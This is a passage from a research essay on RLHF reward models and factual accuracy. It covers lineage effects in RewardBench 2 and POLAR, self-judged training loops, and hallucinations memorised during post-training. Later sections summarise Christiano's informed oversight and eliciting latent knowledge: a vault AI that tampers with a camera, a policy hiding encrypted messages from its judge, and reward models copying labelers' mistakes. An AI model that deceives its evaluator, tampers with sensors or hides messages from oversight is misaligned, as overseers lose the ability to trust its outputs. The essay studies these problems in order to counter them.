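These judges also date from 2024, and many of the finance questions combine stored knowledge with calculation. The pattern may persist in newer models, though. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Chalamalasetti and Vajjala that judges without a reference answer tend to give wrong answers too much credit.

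### What a scorer with the policy's knowledge can do

Suppose a reward model has the same knowledge as the policy and scores each claim by the probability it assigns to the claim being true. With the payoffs of the earlier worked example (1 for a correct claim, −1 for a false one and 0 for abstaining), a date that both models give a 40% chance of being right scores −0.2, so training favours abstaining. Kang and colleagues' conservative reward model discouraged doubtful details in roughly this way.

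Equal knowledge doesn't help when both models share an error. Suppose the church dates from 1340, but both models give 1430 a 60% chance and 1340 a 40% chance. The false date scores 0.2 and the true one −0.2. If the policy initially writes the dates in those proportions, training with the same drift penalty as in the earlier example (β = 0.1) can raise the odds of writing 1430 instead of 1340 about 55-fold. Among answers that give one of the two dates, the share giving the false one would then rise from 60% to about 99%.

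An accurate label could correct this date if the question appeared in the reward model's training data, but it would not supply the dates of other churches. For those, the reward model needs facts in its weights or context that the policy lacks.

A second scorer helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* points out that averaging several judges cannot remove an error they share. Even models from different companies can share errors, as Davidson and colleagues found when GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash accepted the same false share prices 3.3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Prices on some dates may be hard for every model, which would also produce this overlap.

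When a model is trained repeatedly on answers it has judged itself, its judgements soon stop providing useful information. Song and colleagues trained Qwen-1.5 models on their own filtered answers to mathematics problems. Within two or three rounds, the gap in accuracy between the filtered answers and all the answers fell almost to zero. The 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to solve a problem at least once in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. They suggest that the model failed to recognise some of its rare correct answers and filtered them out.

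## Does starting the reward model from the policy's lineage give better results?

In the most direct test so far, a policy improved more with reward models from its own lineage than with reward models from a different branch of the same family. Missing facts probably don't explain the difference, because both branches came from the same pretrained model and their reward models were about equally good at spotting factual errors. In other experiments, small reward models from unrelated families improved much larger policies. The gains were clearest when the reward model was given a reference answer.

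### Seventeen reward models, one policy

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *REWARDBENCH 2*, a benchmark for reward models, and tested whether a high score on it predicts good results in training. In most of the benchmark, the reward model scores four answers to a prompt and passes if the only correct answer gets the highest score, so guessing would pass 25% of the time.

The team then used 17 reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. The policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, is a supervised fine-tuned model from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which learned from the same preference data without a separate reward model, averaged 60.3.

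The reward models differed in their starting point and in their preference data. The Tulu data are 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, some of which include answers from Tulu 3 8B SFT. The Skywork data are 80,000 comparisons from other public datasets. The last column of the table gives the average score when the reward model was used only to pick the best of 16 answers, not to train the policy.

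| Starting point of the reward model | Preference data | Benchmark score | Policy after PPO | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (six models) | Tulu | 49.8 to 60.0 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 67.9 | 60.4 | 53.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL (two models) | Both | 64.8, 68.7 | 59.9, 59.8 | 51.7, 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 56.4 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two models) | Both | 71.9, 72.9 | 55.8, 54.5 | 55.7, 56.4 |
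| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two models) | Skywork | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 | 49.2, 50.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (three models) | Tulu, with preferences flipped | 6.1, 21.9, 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 | 20.8, 39.7, 49.8 |

Some of these reward models differ only in their starting point. Among those trained for one pass on the Tulu data at the same learning rate, the policy scored 59.5 and 60.3 with the two that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, and 56.4 with the one that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Among those trained on both datasets, it scored 60.4 with the Tulu start, and 54.5 and 55.8 with the Llama start. These gaps of three to six points are much larger than the 1.2-point spread among the nine good Tulu reward models.

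The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, barely improved the policy. The policy reached 54.5 with it, close to the 54.2 it reached with a reward model that had learned from flipped preferences and scored below chance on the benchmark. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, so a result near 54 may mean that the policy was at its best before it had changed much.

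### Why missing facts are a poor explanation

The policy and all 17 reward models descend from the same pretrained model:

```
Llama 3.1 8B (pretrained)
├── Tulu 3 8B SFT            (the policy; start of 12 reward models)
│   └── Tulu 3 8B DPO
│       └── Tulu 3 8B RL     (start of 2 reward models)
└── Llama 3.1 8B Instruct    (start of 3 reward models)
```

If most factual knowledge comes from pretraining, as the Llama 2 team assumed, then the Llama and Tulu reward models started with much the same facts. Their scores on the benchmark's factuality questions, where the reward model picks the accurate answer out of four, are consistent with this. With the Tulu data, the best Llama reward model scored 75.4% and the best Tulu one 74.3%. With both datasets, the best Llama one scored 74.3% and the best Tulu one 76.4%.

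A reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.0% on the same questions, so further training of the starting model improved factual skill only a little. It helped more on the rest of the benchmark, where starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of the pretrained model raised the overall average from 64.9 to 72.8. Model size affected factual skill more than further training did, and the best reward models with 70 billion parameters scored about 81% on the factual questions.

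The best-of-16 results are stronger evidence against a gap in knowledge. Tulu 3 8B SFT wrote all the answers, so the reward models were judging the policy's own writing from before reinforcement learning. The three Llama reward models did better at this than any of the Tulu ones. If they had lacked the facts to judge the policy's answers, they should have done badly here too. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated with the best-of-16 result at 0.87, but it predicted little about PPO once the reward model was reasonably good.

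The difference must therefore come from something that matters more in training than in selection. Picking the best of 16 answers keeps the output close to the original policy, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most log 16 − 15/16 ≈ 1.84. PPO can move the policy further, until it produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

Malik and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the reward model fits the policy. They call a reward model "on-policy" if it shares the policy's lineage and "off-policy" if it does not. They found a similar effect for training data. The two reward models trained only on Skywork data started from the policy's own checkpoint, but the policy reached only 57.0 and 58.5 with them. The PPO prompts came from the Tulu data, so these reward models had learned from a different range of prompts. Data can't explain the whole effect, because a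 Llama reward model trained only on Tulu data also did poorly.

Fit describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is the spacing of the scores. Selection depends only on which answer scores highest, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the lead. With the drift penalty in these runs (β = 0.05), a lead of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the better answer by at most e^(0.01/0.05) ≈ 1.2, while a lead of 0.2 multiplies them by up to 55. A reward model could therefore rank answers well and still have little effect on the policy. Malik and colleagues cite related evidence from Razin and colleagues that training depends on how much the scores vary across the policy's answers, but they don't report that variation for these 17 models. They found the same gap when they repeated the off-policy runs with β = 0.0325, but that change in the penalty is too modest to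 rule out a larger difference in the scale of the scores.

The experiment could not test a reward model with different pretraining. PPO is harder to implement when the policy and the reward model use different tokenizers, so the experiment used only reward models that shared the policy's tokenizer. This excluded the reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which had the best benchmark average for its size, 73.3. The experiment also measured average performance on general tasks, but a count of false statements would better test the Llama 2 argument.

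### Smaller reward models and other families

OpenAI's InstructGPT is the best-known case of a large policy trained with a small reward model. The policy had 175 billion parameters and the reward model had 6 billion. OpenAI started the reward model from a version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on public language tasks, and got similar results when it started from plain GPT-3 or the supervised model instead. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time.

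InstructGPT's outputs also contained made-up information about half as often as GPT-3's (21% against 41%) on tasks that came with a source text. In those tasks the reward model had the text in its input, so it needed few stored facts. The result therefore doesn't show how a 6-billion-weight reward model scores a fact stored only in the 175-billion-weight policy. OpenAI published no comparison with a policy trained against a reward model as large as the policy.

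*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) varied the sizes of both the reward model and the policy. A reward model with 6 billion weights replaced the human labelers, and smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, learned from its labels. With larger reward models, the policy gained more before further training became harmful. A policy with 6 billion weights gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but exploited the reward model's errors no more than the smaller policy did. This is mild evidence against the idea that a small reward model is especially dangerous for a large policy. However, the study measured quality by the scores of the model that replaced the labelers, so a falsehood that this model scored highly would have counted as an improvement.

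*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of pairings between reward models and policies. Its reward models, called POLAR, have 1.8 billion and 7 billion weights and started from models in the InternLM2.5 family. A POLAR model reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and its score estimates how close the candidate is to the reference.

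POLAR first learns to tell whether two answers come from the same language model. For a prompt p, let A₁ and A₂ be answers from one model and B₁ an answer from another. The loss is

−log σ( r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B₁) )

so the reward model learns to score the matching pair higher. It then learns from human rankings of three answers, with the best one as the reference and the other two as candidates.

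Dou and colleagues used these reward models to train policies from the InternLM, Llama and Qwen families with PPO and tested the policies on 20 benchmarks. The smaller reward model raised Qwen2.5 32B's average score from 64.5 to 68.6, although that policy has about 18 times as many weights as the reward model. The larger one raised Qwen2.5 32B's score to 70.5 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 47.4 to 56.3. A reward model can therefore work well without sharing the policy's lineage or tokenizer.

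The team also tried five ordinary reward models, which received no reference answer. The results on the knowledge benchmarks are the most relevant to the Llama 2 argument:

| Policy | Knowledge score before training | With five ordinary reward models | With POLAR 1.8B | With POLAR 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 60.9 | 59.9 to 61.1 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.4 | 45.1 to 50.0 | 51.3 | 51.7 |
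| Qwen2.5 7B | 62.0 | 55.2 to 59.5 | 60.4 | 62.6 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.1 | 65.0 to 69.2 | 73.7 | 73.6 |

All five ordinary reward models lowered the knowledge scores of both Qwen policies. This roughly fits the idea that a reward model without the facts encourages wrong answers, though training can lower these scores in other ways. Using a larger reward model from the same family did not prevent the loss. Qwen2.5 32B's knowledge score still fell by two points with WorldPM, one of the five, which Alibaba built on its 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

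These results also include an unplanned test of lineage. Two of the ordinary reward models came from the Skywork team, the smaller derived from Llama 3.1 8B and the larger from Gemma 2 27B. If sharing a lineage helped, the smaller model should have trailed the larger one by less with the Llama policy than with the others. On the overall average, it trailed by 0.2 points with the Llama policy and by 0.4 to 0.8 points with the other three. Any benefit was therefore at most about half a point, far less than the gaps in Malik and colleagues' experiment. Differences this small may be noise, so one comparison can't settle the question.

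POLAR's success depended partly on the reference answer. The team trained the policy, InternLM3 8B, with a 1.8-billion-weight reward model that had learned from the same human rankings but without references or the special pretraining. The policy's knowledge score fell slightly, from 60.9 to 60.4. Adding references raised the score to 63.0, and adding the pretraining as well raised it to 64.4. About two-thirds of the improvement over the ordinary reward model therefore came from the extra information in the reward model's context.

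References were also more useful for scoring than for imitation. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5 7B directly on the reference answers lowered its knowledge score from 62.0 to 58.4. Training it with POLAR 7B, which used the same references to score the policy's own answers, raised the score from 62.0 to 62.6. We would expect a difference in this direction from Schulman's argument about imitation.

In *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a scorer from a different lineage also worked. Qwen2.5 72B Instruct compared each answer with the known correct one, and the policy received a reward only if they matched. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, accuracy rose by 16 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 14 for OLMo 2 7B and 13 for Qwen2.5 7B, the one policy from the scorer's own family. Lineage made no visible difference, and the scorer did not need to have learned the answers because they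 were in its context.

### A shared starting point can still fit badly

In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied policies and reward models that all started from Llama 2 7B. They trained ten of each on different amounts of data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and combined them in reinforcement learning. Better policies and reward models generally led to better results, until a point where improving either model further brought no gain.

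To find out why, the team showed people pairs of answers that two of the policies had written to 1,000 prompts. The best reward model disagreed with people's preferences on about 40% of the pairs according to the main text, or 35% according to the abstract. The same reward model was good at telling better from worse answers in the Stack Exchange data, but not in the policies' own writing, even though it shared their base model.

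Some of that disagreement would occur with any scorer, because people disagree with one another. InstructGPT's labelers differed on about 27% of comparisons. Their task was different, but this suggests that the reward model's own errors account for much less than 40%. The experiment also measured preferences instead of truth. It shows that a shared starting point isn't enough for a good fit, but because it didn't include a reward model from another base, it can't show whether a different starting point would have been worse.

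Lu and colleagues went on to look for prompts where the fit was especially bad. Their measure, SEAM, combines the size of the reward model's errors with the chance that the policy writes the answers in question:

SEAM(I) = Σ P(rᵢ | I) · ε(rᵢ)

Here I is the prompt, the rᵢ are answers known to be worse than a good answer r, P(rᵢ | I) is the policy's probability of writing rᵢ, and ε(rᵢ) is how far the reward model scores rᵢ above r, or zero if it scores rᵢ lower. An error on an answer the policy never writes does no harm in training, so it should get little weight.

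In practice, the team replaced the probability with its logarithm divided by the length of the answer, which makes the scores negative, and treated the lowest scores as the worst. As a result, when two answers have errors of the same size, the less likely one is scored as worse, which is the reverse of what the definition was meant to do.

The measure was still useful. Leaving out the 20% of prompts that scored worst on it improved the results of reinforcement learning by 4.5%, while leaving out a random 20% made no significant difference. The measure worked best when GPT-4 wrote the inferior answers. Answers designed to trick the reward model were less useful because the policy would hardly ever write them.

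### What developers have disclosed

Developers differ in how they start their reward models, and several have not published the details. Meta started the Llama 2 reward models from chat checkpoints but used a pretrained checkpoint for Llama 3, contrary to its earlier advice about chat models. DeepSeek started the reward model for DeepSeek-V3 from that model's supervised checkpoints. Google used a reward model about ten times as large as the policy for Gemma 2, which fits the view that a better-informed reward model does no harm.

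| Model or study | Starting point of the reward model | Size of the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | GPT-3, fine-tuned on public language tasks | 6 billion weights, for policies of up to 175 billion |
| Llama 2, 2023 | Chat checkpoints | Several sizes |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Gemma 2, 2024 | Undisclosed | About ten times the policy |
| Llama 3, 2024 | Pretrained checkpoint | Undisclosed |
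| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Supervised checkpoints of the same model | Same as the policy, by implication |
| Qwen2.5, 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Dou and colleagues, 2025 | InternLM2.5 | 1.8 and 7 billion, for policies of up to 32 billion |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | Qwen2.5 72B Instruct, with no further training | 72 billion, for policies of 7 to 72 billion |

The entries for 2025 and 2026 are research projects, so the table gives little information about how companies train their current leading models. A developer can also match the reward model to the policy through the reward model's training data. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 reward model on answers from Qwen checkpoints at several stages of training. Similarly, the cautious reward model that worked for Kang and colleagues learned from answers by a model much like the policy.

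### The costs of a shared lineage

A reward model from the policy's lineage is likely to share its mistakes, as in the earlier example where both models had the wrong date for the village church. It may also favour familiar writing. Malik and colleagues had eight language models answer 977 prompts and compared how different reward models ranked the answers. Reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each ranked answers from their own family higher than the other reward models did. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when they compared only reward models with the same training data.

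*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reports a related bias in language models that act as judges. Judges gave higher scores to models that more often made the same mistakes as they did, even after the analysis adjusted for differences in accuracy.

A reward model's general preference for the policy's style does little harm in reinforcement learning, because every answer to a prompt comes from the same policy and gets the same boost in score. Mistakes that the reward model shares with the policy are worse, because they raise the scores of particular false answers that the policy already tends to give.

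Reward models also inherit strengths and weaknesses from the models they are built on. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the best reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct got 71.6% of the mathematics questions right. The best one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct got 66.7%, and even the Llama reward model with 70 billion weights got only 69.9%. A team that trains a Llama policy on mathematics might therefore lose accuracy by insisting on a Llama reward model.

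The starting model's later training can also carry over to the reward model. With both datasets, a reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 89.8% on safety questions, and one built on the later DPO model scored 86.0%. The DPO-based reward model scored higher on factual questions (75.2% compared with 73.3%) and mathematics questions (62.8% compared with 57.9%). The latest checkpoint in a lineage therefore isn't always the best one to start from.

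### When the policy changes and the reward model does not

A reward model built from the same checkpoint as the policy matches it only at first. Reinforcement learning then changes the policy's weights, while the reward model usually stays fixed until the developers train a new one. The policy can get better at recalling facts and can also learn falsehoods.

Yang and colleagues measured how much training improved recall in policies that answered factual questions without writing out any reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training data, and accuracy still rose by about 27% in relative terms, averaged over three model families and three of the four question sets. Training made little difference on the fourth set, SimpleQA, where the models had rarely known the answer to begin with.

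The policies mostly became better at producing facts they had already stored. Before training, the team sampled 128 answers to each question. Among test questions that the policy initially got wrong, training fixed about 84% of those with at least 65 correct samples, about 52% of those with 9 to 16, and only 6 to 13% of those with none. After training, a policy often did as well in one or two attempts as the original did in 16 or 32, but with 256 attempts the original did almost as well.

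A reward model from the original checkpoint would therefore have most of these facts in its weights, though perhaps in a form that is hard to use. The experiment doesn't show that such a model could reward them, because the scorer had access to the correct answer. Training questions whose correct answer never appeared in the 128 samples made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. For these questions, a correct answer occasionally turned up during training, and the reward made it more likely.

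If the reward model had instead ranked answers by how likely the original policy was to give them, it would have scored a rare correct answer below the usual wrong one. Training would then have suppressed the answers that produced most of the improvement. A real reward model might do better, because models sometimes recognise correct answers they rarely produce, as Gemma 2 did with the Volvo bus.

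In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that policies can also acquire false beliefs in this way. They trained six open models on factual questions with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and 25 to 55% of its sentences contained a false statement. When the final answer was correct, the reward reinforced those false statements too.

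For each false statement h in a rewarded answer, the team wrote a multiple-choice question that had h as one of its options. They then tested saved copies of the policy and calculated

m(h) = (average recall of h after the update) − (recall of h just before it)

where recall is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. Recall rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For false statements that the models had written about questions outside the training data, which earned no reward, it rose by only 0.17 points. The reward was therefore the likely cause, and a general change in the models' confidence was not.

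Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge that picking a false option in a test is different from volunteering it in an answer. In a second test, they added the correct option, "None of the above." After the models were rewarded for an answer containing the false statement, they chose "None of the above" 7.23 percentage points less often. Their probability of writing the false statement in reply to the original question also rose sharply.

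Recall of false statements was almost the same whether or not the model had retracted them in its reasoning, differing by at most 0.18 points for each of the six models. The effect was strongest on hard questions, probably because the training method gives a correct answer more weight when most attempts fail. Hard questions also contributed most to recall in Yang and colleagues' experiment, where the models wrote no reasoning. A small penalty for drifting from the starting policy reduced the effect on one of the two question sets by only about half a point.

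The final answers in this experiment received accurate rewards, so a better-informed scorer of final answers would not have prevented the problem. The scorer would also have had to check the reasoning.

These results give a developer reasons both for and against building a new reward model from the latest policy. The new reward model might more easily use facts that the policy has learned to recall, but it would also start with any falsehoods that the policy has memorised, which a reward model from an earlier checkpoint would be less likely to share. Neither experiment trained reward models from its checkpoints. In Malik and colleagues' tests, the two reward models that started from the finished Tulu 3 8B RL, a later checkpoint than the policy, gave results of 59.8 and 59.9, compared with 60.4 for one that started from the policy's own checkpoint with the same data. The later start brought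 no benefit there, though that policy had not yet gone through the training that would have created a mismatch.

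## If the reward model has the knowledge, will it use it to score?

A reward model uses what it knows only as far as this helps it predict the labels. If labelers can tell true claims from false ones, a reward model that has the facts predicts their choices better by using them. But if labelers tend to approve a certain kind of falsehood, the model predicts their choices better by scoring that kind highly, even when it has the facts to reject it. Experiments show that language models often hold information about truth that their outputs don't reflect. It is much less certain that training on flawed preference labels makes a reward model use this information when it scores.

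### A more capable overseer can still miss things

Paul Christiano described an early version of the problem in his 2016 post *The informed oversight problem*. An agent A (in RLHF, the policy) chooses an action y, and a second agent B (the reward model) gives it a reward B(y). B tries to make the reward match the action's true value, U(y), so that A does its best to produce something valuable. It may not be enough for B to be more capable than A, as a teacher is more capable than the pupil whose essay they mark.

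Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, credit Christiano with the point that a judge's greater intelligence is not enough. Their example is a system that learns to write novels from a large collection of human ones. Even if it is much less intelligent than the person judging its work, it can copy a novel and reword it enough to defeat a text search. Anyone who compared the two books would notice the copying, but the system knows which book it copied and the judge doesn't.

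Arbital gives an example in which A doesn't cheat. A finds one of a Sudoku puzzle's many solutions and hands in only some of the squares, which are valuable if they belong to a complete solution. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of the solutions it finds differ from A's, so it can't easily tell whether A's squares can be completed. B could check a full grid directly, but when the grid is partial, A still has most of the evidence that it is correct.

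In another example, B must reward cat pictures only if they contain no hidden message. A could encrypt a message and store it in the least significant bits of the image, which should be random. Without the key, B cannot tell the encrypted message from random bits, so it has to give both kinds of picture the same score. The uninformed reward model had the same problem with the church dates, but here more knowledge of the world would not help B.

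One proposed solution is to let B see A's thoughts as well as its action. B would then have all of A's information, but it would have to understand how A thinks. Christiano suggested A could instead produce a report alongside its action, such as a list of the books it drew on. Training would have to reward A for an informative report even when the report lowers the novel's score. Taylor and colleagues point out that nobody knows what form such a report should take if it is to expose offences the developers haven't thought of.

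Starting a reward model from the policy's weights gives it many of the facts the policy has stored, but not a record of which book the policy copied in a particular case.

### A vault, a camera and two reporters

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, start from a model that already has the relevant information and ask how to train it to report what it knows. Their example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. It works as follows:

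1. A model called the predictor receives the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next.
2. People watch predicted videos and judge how good the outcome looks. Another model learns to predict their judgements.
3. The system searches for a sequence of actions whose predicted video would get a good judgement, and carries it out.

Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predicted video would look perfect, so the search could select that sequence.

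The predictor must represent the tampering in some form to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can't reliably label the complicated cases, so they train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure what happened, and hope it will also answer truthfully in the complicated ones.

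Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

- **The direct translator** converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and converts it into an answer such as "in the thief's bag".
- **The human simulator** takes the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

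In the simple cases people believe the truth, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. They disagree about the theft. The direct translator reports that the diamond has gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If training produces the human simulator, the system again has an incentive to fool people. (Lang and colleagues' evaluator, who judges events by what the log suggests, creates the same incentive.)

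Better training data solves only part of the problem. One way to get it is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool observers, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person might think of, and the operator uses one of them. An observer who checks only three others will miss the tampering, so a reporter that simulates that observer will disagree with the operator's label. But the reporter could learn to simulate an unusually thorough observer who checks all 100. It would then match the labels and still miss tampering that no person could understand.

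Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in every plausible case, so they reject a method once they find one plausible case in which it fails. Their argument shows that good performance in training does not guarantee a direct translator, but it does not show that a human simulator is more likely.

### How far the comparison fits a reward model

A reward model built from the policy's weights resembles a reporter, since both add a new output to a network that already has knowledge, and both learn from human judgements. Suppose the village church dates from 1340 and an answer says 1430. A reward model that works like the direct translator gives the answer a low score because its weights contain the right date. One that works like the human simulator predicts whether the labeler would believe the answer. When labelers can't check the date, only the second approach helps predict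 their choices.

The comparison fails in one respect. The reporter reads the predictor's activations while the predictor is working, but a reward model copied from the policy processes the finished text separately, without access to the policy's activations. In a standard language model, activations depend only on the weights and the text so far, so an exact copy reading the same text would reproduce them. In practice, reward training changes the copy's weights, reinforcement learning changes the policy's, and the policy's context may have included information that the reward model never receives.

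A reward model's score also combines accuracy with tone, length and usefulness, whereas a developer can ask a reporter about the diamond alone. A low score for an answer containing 1430 may mean that the date is wrong or that the answer is curt. If labelers prefer a pleasant false answer to an abrupt true one, the reward model may score the false answer higher even if it makes full use of its knowledge of the date.

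In other ways, ordinary facts are an easier case than the vault. Christiano and colleagues worry most about models that understand the world through concepts people don't have, which would make translation difficult, but people and language models both have the concept of a date. The thorough human simulator is also less of a problem, because a reward model that predicted what a diligent historian would conclude about the church would be nearly as useful as one that tracked the truth. But reward models learn from labelers who have only a few minutes for each answer.

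### When labelers make predictable mistakes

In the discussion so far, the training labels have all been correct. Christiano and colleagues note that labelers' mistakes favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator can copy them. A small example shows how strong this effect can be.

Suppose labelers judge 1,000 claims about the dates of churches. Half are true, and the labelers approve all of them. Of the 500 false claims, 400 only state a date, and the labelers look it up and reject the claim. The other 100 also cite a page of the parish register. The labelers sometimes trust the citation and don't look up the date, so they approve 30 of these claims and reject 70.

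We can compare two reward models that both encode the date of every church. Each returns the probability p that a labeler will approve a claim. For the truth tracker, p depends only on whether the claim is true, while for the approval tracker it also depends on whether the claim cites the register. The loss for a claim is −log p if the labeler approved it and −log(1 − p) if the labeler rejected it.

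The truth tracker has to give all false claims the same score. Labelers approved 30 of the 500, so its best score for them is 0.06, and its average loss over all 1,000 claims is

−(30 · log 0.06 + 470 · log 0.94) / 1,000 ≈ 0.113

The approval tracker can give 0.3 to false claims with a reference and 0 to the rest. Its average loss is

−(30 · log 0.3 + 70 · log 0.7) / 1,000 ≈ 0.061

| Reward model | Score for a true claim | Score for a false claim without a reference | Score for a false claim with a reference | Average loss |
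|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth tracker | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.113 |
| Approval tracker | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.061 |

The approval tracker's loss is a little over half the truth tracker's, so training favours the approval tracker. Although only 3% of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the full set is more than 10²² times as probable under the approval tracker's scores as under the truth tracker's. A mild built-in tendency to learn the truth would not outweigh that difference.

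The mistakes have this effect because they are predictable. If labelers had approved 30 false claims at random, regardless of style, knowing about the references would not help predict the labels. Both reward models would then score every false claim at about 0.06 and have the same loss.

The approval tracker still uses its knowledge of dates, since it scores true claims above false ones in either style. A policy that has the knowledge to give the right date therefore gets the most reward by doing so. The harm comes when the policy lacks that knowledge. Suppose labelers approve "I don't know" 20% of the time, and both reward models score it 0.2. Under the truth tracker, a guess scores higher on average only if it has at least a 15% chance of being right. Under the approval tracker, a guess with an invented reference always scores higher, because it gets 0.3 even when it is wrong.

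If labelers never looked up dates that came with a reference, they would approve true and false claims of this kind equally often. Knowing the correct date would then not help predict their choices, so training would not teach the reward model to use the date when scoring these claims, however firmly its weights had stored it.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to limit the effect of labelers' mistakes. One is to penalize an answer only if a person considers it clearly worse than an alternative. This removes many arbitrary labels, but it doesn't remove the labels of someone who believes a false reference. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how the labeler might be wrong. If the critic raised a doubt about the reference, the labeler could decline to judge the claim, which would keep the mistake out of the data. If learning the direct translator took 10,000 examples,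 they think the remaining error rate would have to be well below one in 10,000.

### Could truth be the easier thing to learn?

One reason for hope is that a pretrained model already distinguishes true statements from false ones, at least on many subjects, because doing so helps it predict text. The labels then only have to teach the reward model to score by a distinction it already makes. Labelers' mistakes are more complicated to learn, since they depend on who the labelers are, what they know and what impresses them. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) make this argument for strong models in general in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They reason that a model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code does what the user asked, so a weak supervisor doesn't need to teach it that.

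Christiano and colleagues considered a similar argument, that a penalty on complexity might favour a direct translator over a human simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator only needs to locate the relevant concepts in the predictor. They objected that the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor grows and its concepts become less like human ones. The human simulator stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor it becomes the simpler of the two.

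The human simulator may be easy for a language model to learn from the start, because pretraining includes a vast amount of text about what people believe, find convincing and get wrong. Christiano and colleagues say in an appendix that a reporter trained together with its predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's model of people. They don't treat this reuse as the main difficulty, because a reporter could learn to simulate people without it.

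A limit on computation might favour the translator instead. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so the translator can look up the answer, while the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude. A reward model has such a limit because it processes the answer in a single pass. But some human mistakes take almost no computation to predict. For example, a person may trust a false claim about when a church was built because it cites a register, and noticing the citation is much easier than recalling the correct date.

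Christiano and colleagues also propose comparing a reporter's answers across many situations. Suppose a plan has a harmless-looking feature that, unknown to people, gives it a 49% chance of disabling the camera, while the vault has only a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond will look safe about half the time. People think tampering and a successful defence are equally rare, so when the diamond looks safe, a human simulator assigns them equal probability. Over many plans with this feature, it reports tampering 25% of the time and a successful defence 25% of the time, but hardly ever both. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, with no unusual correlation between the two.

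That suspicious pattern could reveal the human simulator, although Christiano and colleagues think a bad reporter could probably learn to avoid it. For the reward models in the worked example, a much simpler check would be enough. A developer could attach a reference to claims known to be false and see whether the scores rise. This check works only for weaknesses the developer has already thought of.

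The hopeful reply holds only if models contain usable information about truth and training on imperfect labels teaches them to use that information rather than copy the labelers' mistakes. The arguments so far don't settle either condition, so experiments have to.

### Knowledge that the output leaves out

There is fairly strong evidence that models contain such information. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations to test whether a probe could still find the right answer when the model gave a wrong one.

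The researchers measured how reliably each method scored true statements above false ones. The models' outputs were much less reliable when Bob was in the prompt. The best probe recovered 89% of this drop, or 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. The models had learned to give Bob's answers but still retained the correct ones.

The probes worked especially well in the middle layers, but a reward head reads the last layer. Reward training could teach the network to carry the information forward to the head, but only if that information helped predict the labels. The quirky models are also a convenient test case, because the researchers created their errors with a simple rule.

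*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues), the study that found the hidden answer about the Volvo bus, tested three open models on ordinary factual questions. It compared methods of ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A classifier trained on the models' hidden representations revealed an average of 40% more knowledge than any method that relied on their outputs.

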